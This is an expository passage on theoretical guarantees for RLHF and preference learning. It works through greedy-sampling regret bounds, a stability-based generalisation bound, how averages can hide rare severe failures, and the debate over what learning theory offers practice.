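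Most guarantees also assume that future prompts come from the same distribution as the training prompts. Suppose legal questions make up one training prompt in a thousand, and a policy fails on all of them but is perfect elsewhere. With rewards between 0 and 1, its average loss is 0.001. If a law firm adopts the model and legal questions rise to one prompt in ten, the average loss becomes 0.1. Users who search for prompts that break the model can push the loss higher. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), an account of deep learning theory, lists distribution shift and adversarial robustness among the topics classical generalisation theory does not address.

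Even with a fixed prompt distribution, an average can hide rare, severe failures. Consider two policies:

| Policy | Behaviour | Average loss | Severe failures in 10 million prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dull | Loses 0.02 on every prompt | 0.02 | 0 |
| Erratic | Matches the best policy, except on one prompt in 10,000, where it gives dangerous advice and loses 1 | 0.0001 | 1,000 |

The erratic policy is 200 times better by average regret. A regret bound can rule it out only if ε is below 0.0001. If the number of labels grows as 1/ε², reaching that level takes a million times as many labels as reaching ε = 0.1. Giving dangerous advice a much lower reward makes the bound worse. If such advice is a thousand times as bad as a dull answer, its reward must be lower by 20 instead of 1, so R_max is at least 20 and the factor e^(R_max) is at least 485 million.

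Direct testing takes far fewer resources. If a model answers 30,000 randomly drawn prompts without a severe failure, we can be 95% confident that it fails severely on fewer than one in 10,000 such prompts. The test still requires prompts that resemble real ones and someone who can recognise a severe failure.

### The greedy-sampling theorem

Wu and colleagues' algorithm is simple. In each round, the learner draws one response from its current policy and one from π_ref, and a labeller compares them. The learner then refits its estimate of the reward, or of the win rates, and adopts the best KL-penalised policy for that estimate. It adds no exploration bonus and no deduction for uncertainty. An offline version does the same once, with a fixed dataset.

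For Bradley-Terry choices and rewards between 0 and 1, the offline proof has three steps. First, the gap in J_β is at most 1/β times the average squared error of the estimated reward, so halving the error cuts this limit to a quarter. Second, every candidate for the best policy makes each response at most e^(1/β) times as likely as π_ref does. The proof uses this to replace the error on responses the policy writes with e^(2/β) times the error on pairs drawn from π_ref. Third, a union bound over the N candidate reward functions limits the error on the dataset. The result is that

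6·e^(2/β + 1)·C·log(N/δ)/(β·ε)

comparisons are enough. C is the largest ratio between a pair's probability under π_ref and its probability in the data. Earlier work had also needed only order 1/ε comparisons for Bradley-Terry choices, but with pessimism. For general preferences, the best previous result was order 1/ε².

The theorem covers any finite class that contains the true reward, including a class of networks with rounded weights. Response length does not appear in its bound, but β appears in an exponent. The next table uses the easiest class, with only two candidates, and sets C = 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. Its last column shows the most a developer could lose in J_β by keeping π_ref, for rewards between 0 and 1.

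| β | Comparisons, Bradley-Terry | Comparisons, general preferences | Largest loss without training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,400 | 3.5 million | 0.12 |
| 1/3 | 730,000 | 8 × 10¹⁴ | 0.34 |
| 0.05 | 3 × 10²¹ | 3 × 10⁷⁶ | 0.80 |
| 0.01 | 4 × 10⁹¹ | 3 × 10³⁵⁶ | 0.94 |

At β = 1, the number of comparisons is manageable, but meeting a tolerance of 0.1 is hardly better than not training. For a network with 8 billion weights, every Bradley-Terry figure is about 2 × 10¹⁰ times larger.

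Some of this growth is unavoidable. Suppose two answers each have a probability of 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ under π_ref, and the learner knows that one of them earns the only reward but not which. At β = 0.05, the best policy scores about 0.106 in J_β, while a learner that has seen neither answer can score close to zero at best. If the data comes from π_ref, it takes about 17 million comparisons on average before either answer appears, which is far fewer than 3 × 10²¹. Wu and colleagues say it is unclear whether their exponential factors are necessary.

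The online theorems are stated with a factor of e^(1/β), but the appendix arrives at e^(2/β) for Bradley-Terry choices and e^(9/β) for general preferences. They also contain the eluder dimension, which can be enormous for neural networks. Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, remove that quantity. When the learner observes rewards directly, their bound on the total gap over T rounds is of order

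(1/β)·e^(2/β)·log T·log(N·T/δ).

The exponential term remains. Wang and colleagues find that greedy sampling has a better guarantee than an algorithm with an exploration bonus when the KL penalty is strong, but a worse one when the penalty is weak.

All these theorems measure the gap in J_β. A developer who cares only about the win rate has to convert the guarantee, and *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (2026) shows that the conversion adds a term proportional to β·T, where T is the number of rounds. Averaged over the rounds, that term stays proportional to β and does not shrink as T grows.

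The theorems bound the number of labels needed, not the computation needed to produce a policy. Greedy sampling avoids the heavy calculations that optimism and pessimism require, but the learner still has to find the best-fitting reward and sample exactly from π_ref·exp(r̂/β). Exact sampling is trivial with six possible responses, but for text, developers have to approximate it with reinforcement learning or generate many drafts and discard most of them.

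Wu and colleagues used six responses in their simulations and described each prompt and response by five numbers. They ran the algorithm they had analysed, with β = 1 in the main comparison and β = 1/2 and 1/3 in further runs. The Bradley-Terry test isolates the effect of an exploration bonus well, because it compares greedy sampling with the same algorithm plus a bonus of weight 0.3 or 0.5. Both learned at a similar rate, and greedy sampling ended with slightly higher total regret. For general preferences, the original optimistic method was too hard to implement, so they used a tournament between sampled responses instead. As the appendix describes the Bradley-Terry set-up, rewards would average about 3, outside the range of 0 to 1 that the theorem assumes, unless the code rescales them.

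The paper therefore gives a developer who uses a strong KL penalty a good reason to try greedy sampling before adding an exploration bonus. It does not justify a particular labelling budget or show that greedy sampling will find answers the base model rarely writes. The exponential constant in Wu and colleagues' logarithmic regret bound allows for a very long initial period of poor performance, so the bound is compatible with Xie, Foster and colleagues' proof that online DPO can stall for exponentially many rounds.

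### The stability bound

*Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (January 2026) proves a bound that does not contain the number of features. The proof relies on algorithmic stability: if replacing one training prompt barely changes the trained policy's score on any prompt, then its scores on the training prompts are a good guide to its scores on new ones. For n training prompts, the gap in J_β is of order √(Γ/n), ignoring logarithmic factors, where Γ depends on how the features vary.

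The theorem covers rewards that are linear in d known features, and policies that are log-linear in the same features relative to π_ref. It also assumes the learner has much more information than a developer has. The learner is given the true reward of every response, so there are no human comparisons and no reward model. The same weights are optimal for every training prompt, so the data contains no conflicting evidence. The learner can lack information only about directions in which the features did not vary during training.

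The main assumption, called feature coverage, requires every feature vector, for every prompt and response, to lie within a distance of order 1/n of the directions seen in training. A single rare type of prompt can violate this. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 has features that no other prompt shares. A sample of 60,000 prompts has a 55% chance of missing that type, and the distance is then as large as the missing feature. The theorem therefore excludes by assumption much of the difficulty of generalising to new kinds of prompts.

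A lemma in the proof also assumes that the feature vectors of all responses to a prompt are linearly independent, which requires at least as many features as responses. For 100-token responses, that is about 10⁵¹¹ features. The main theorems don't list this assumption, although their proofs use the lemma. The lemma probably holds without this assumption, because features vary in the same directions under every policy that gives each response nonzero probability.

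The other place is Γ, which contains the largest eigenvalue of the features' covariance matrix divided by the product of its smallest positive eigenvalues on two nearly identical datasets. Suppose each prompt has K equally likely responses, each with its own feature of length 1, and the features are the same for every prompt. Then every positive eigenvalue is 1/K, so the ratio is K. If the features are not independent, the ratio may be much smaller, but a developer would have to measure it.

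The bound is vacuous even in the best case. If β = 1, the feature vectors and true weights have length at most 1, and coverage is perfect, the smallest possible Γ is 24. For 60,000 prompts and 95% confidence, the bound on the gap is then about 5.1, while keeping π_ref would lose at most 0.5.

The basic theorem assumes that the learner finds an exact stationary point, where the slope of the training objective is zero. To match the theorem's rate, practical algorithms need about n² steps of full gradient ascent or n⁴ steps of the stochastic version, where n is the number of prompts. With 60,000 prompts, that is about 3.6 billion full-gradient steps or 10¹⁹ stochastic steps.

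The experiments ran the analysed algorithms on artificial features designed to satisfy the theory, and none used a language model or human preferences. They tested the 1/√n rate with 7 to 22 prompts and features that varied in 24 or 32 directions. Each prompt could reveal only one new direction, so even the largest sample left some directions unseen. Over this range, 1/√n falls by just 44%, so it would be hard to distinguish from other rates.

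The paper's impact statement warns that its bounds may not capture the risks when human preferences are complex and non-linear, so developers who rely on the bounds in safety-critical domains could underestimate alignment errors. It adds that a stable algorithm will faithfully reproduce any social biases in its training data, so developers also need to audit that data. The theorem supports the narrower claim that, if rewards are linear and the prompts cover the features well, adding features does not by itself require more prompts.

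### What is learning theory for?

Some researchers think such bounds are of very little use if they can't forecast how many labels a developer needs. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025), which studies bounds for optimising prompts, states that a vacuous bound "offers no practical insight".

Bansal, Kaplun and Barak (2020), in *Understanding generalization requires rethinking deep learning?*, explain why tighter constants would not solve the problem. They cite experiments by Zhang and colleagues in which networks classified all their training data correctly but did no better than chance on new data. Similarly, a reward model large enough to memorise 60,000 labels assigned by coin flips would have 100% accuracy on its training data and 50% on new pairs. A bound that depends only on the size of the model class and the number of labels must allow for that 50-point gap, even when the labels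 are real.

Stability was an early hope for avoiding this problem because it depends on the training algorithm as well as the class. *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, a critical blog post, describes a 2015 proof that networks trained for a small number of sufficiently small steps are stable. The author remembers "cautious optimism" at the time that such results would lead to useful bounds for realistic networks. Compression later produced such bounds for some language models, because a network that has memorised coin flips has no short description.

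Defenders of the theory claim that it offers explanations and sometimes practical algorithms, not forecasts of sample size. *From Approximation to Emergence* concedes that worst-case counting is often too coarse for deep learning practice, but credits the classical theory with explaining why larger classes need more data and why some classes can't be learned at all without assumptions about the data. *Learning Theory*, a blog post written in the field's defence, lists "the occasional very practical algorithm" among the field's benefits. Its example is structural risk minimisation, which uses risk bounds to balance a model's fit to the data against its complexity.

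Preference learning also has theoretical results that are useful without a bound with realistic constants. Analyzing coverage led Huang, Zhan and colleagues to χPO. Gopalan and colleagues used a three-response example to show a failure that unlimited data doesn't fix. Foster and colleagues' conditional hardness result gives researchers a reason not to look for a loss function that makes exploration efficient in both labels and computation for every linear softmax problem. Each result still leaves open how often the relevant conditions arise in practice.

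Guarantees can also help compare approaches. Su and Wu (2026), in *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Outperform?*, ask whether to train one model for a whole task or several specialised models for its parts. In their analysis, when the parts are independent, the hardest part determines how much data the specialised models need. When later parts depend on earlier ones, the difficulties accumulate and the specialised models lose some of their advantage. A developer could test this prediction. But comparing two upper bounds shows only which method has the better guarantee, unless matching lower bounds show that the methods need that much data. For example, Wang and colleagues find that greedy sampling has the better guarantee when the KL penalty is strong, yet in Wu and colleagues' simulations at β = 1, the strongest penalty they tried, the methods with a bonus did slightly better.

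*Position* (2026), an essay on machine-learning research, argues that idealised theory provides precise definitions and constraints, but that papers often don't state its observable consequences for real systems. To make theory easier to test, it proposes asking what researchers should see if an idea about a mechanism is right. Comparing PEPO's minimum with a plain average would answer that question for pessimism.

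In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) observe that theory plays little part in the daily practice of deep learning. They favour accurate predictions of average behaviour over rigorous worst-case bounds, and they take physics as their model, with its solvable special cases and simple laws that experiments can refute. They want such a theory to provide rigorous foundations for AI safety, among other goals.

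"Worst case" in these theorems usually refers to the hardest learning problem that satisfies the assumptions. For that problem, the theorem still bounds an average over prompts, so it gives no protection against the worst prompt. A developer worried about rare safety failures would need a theorem about individual prompts or about the probability of a severe failure. Neither the greedy-sampling theorem nor the stability bound on the average gap provides this.
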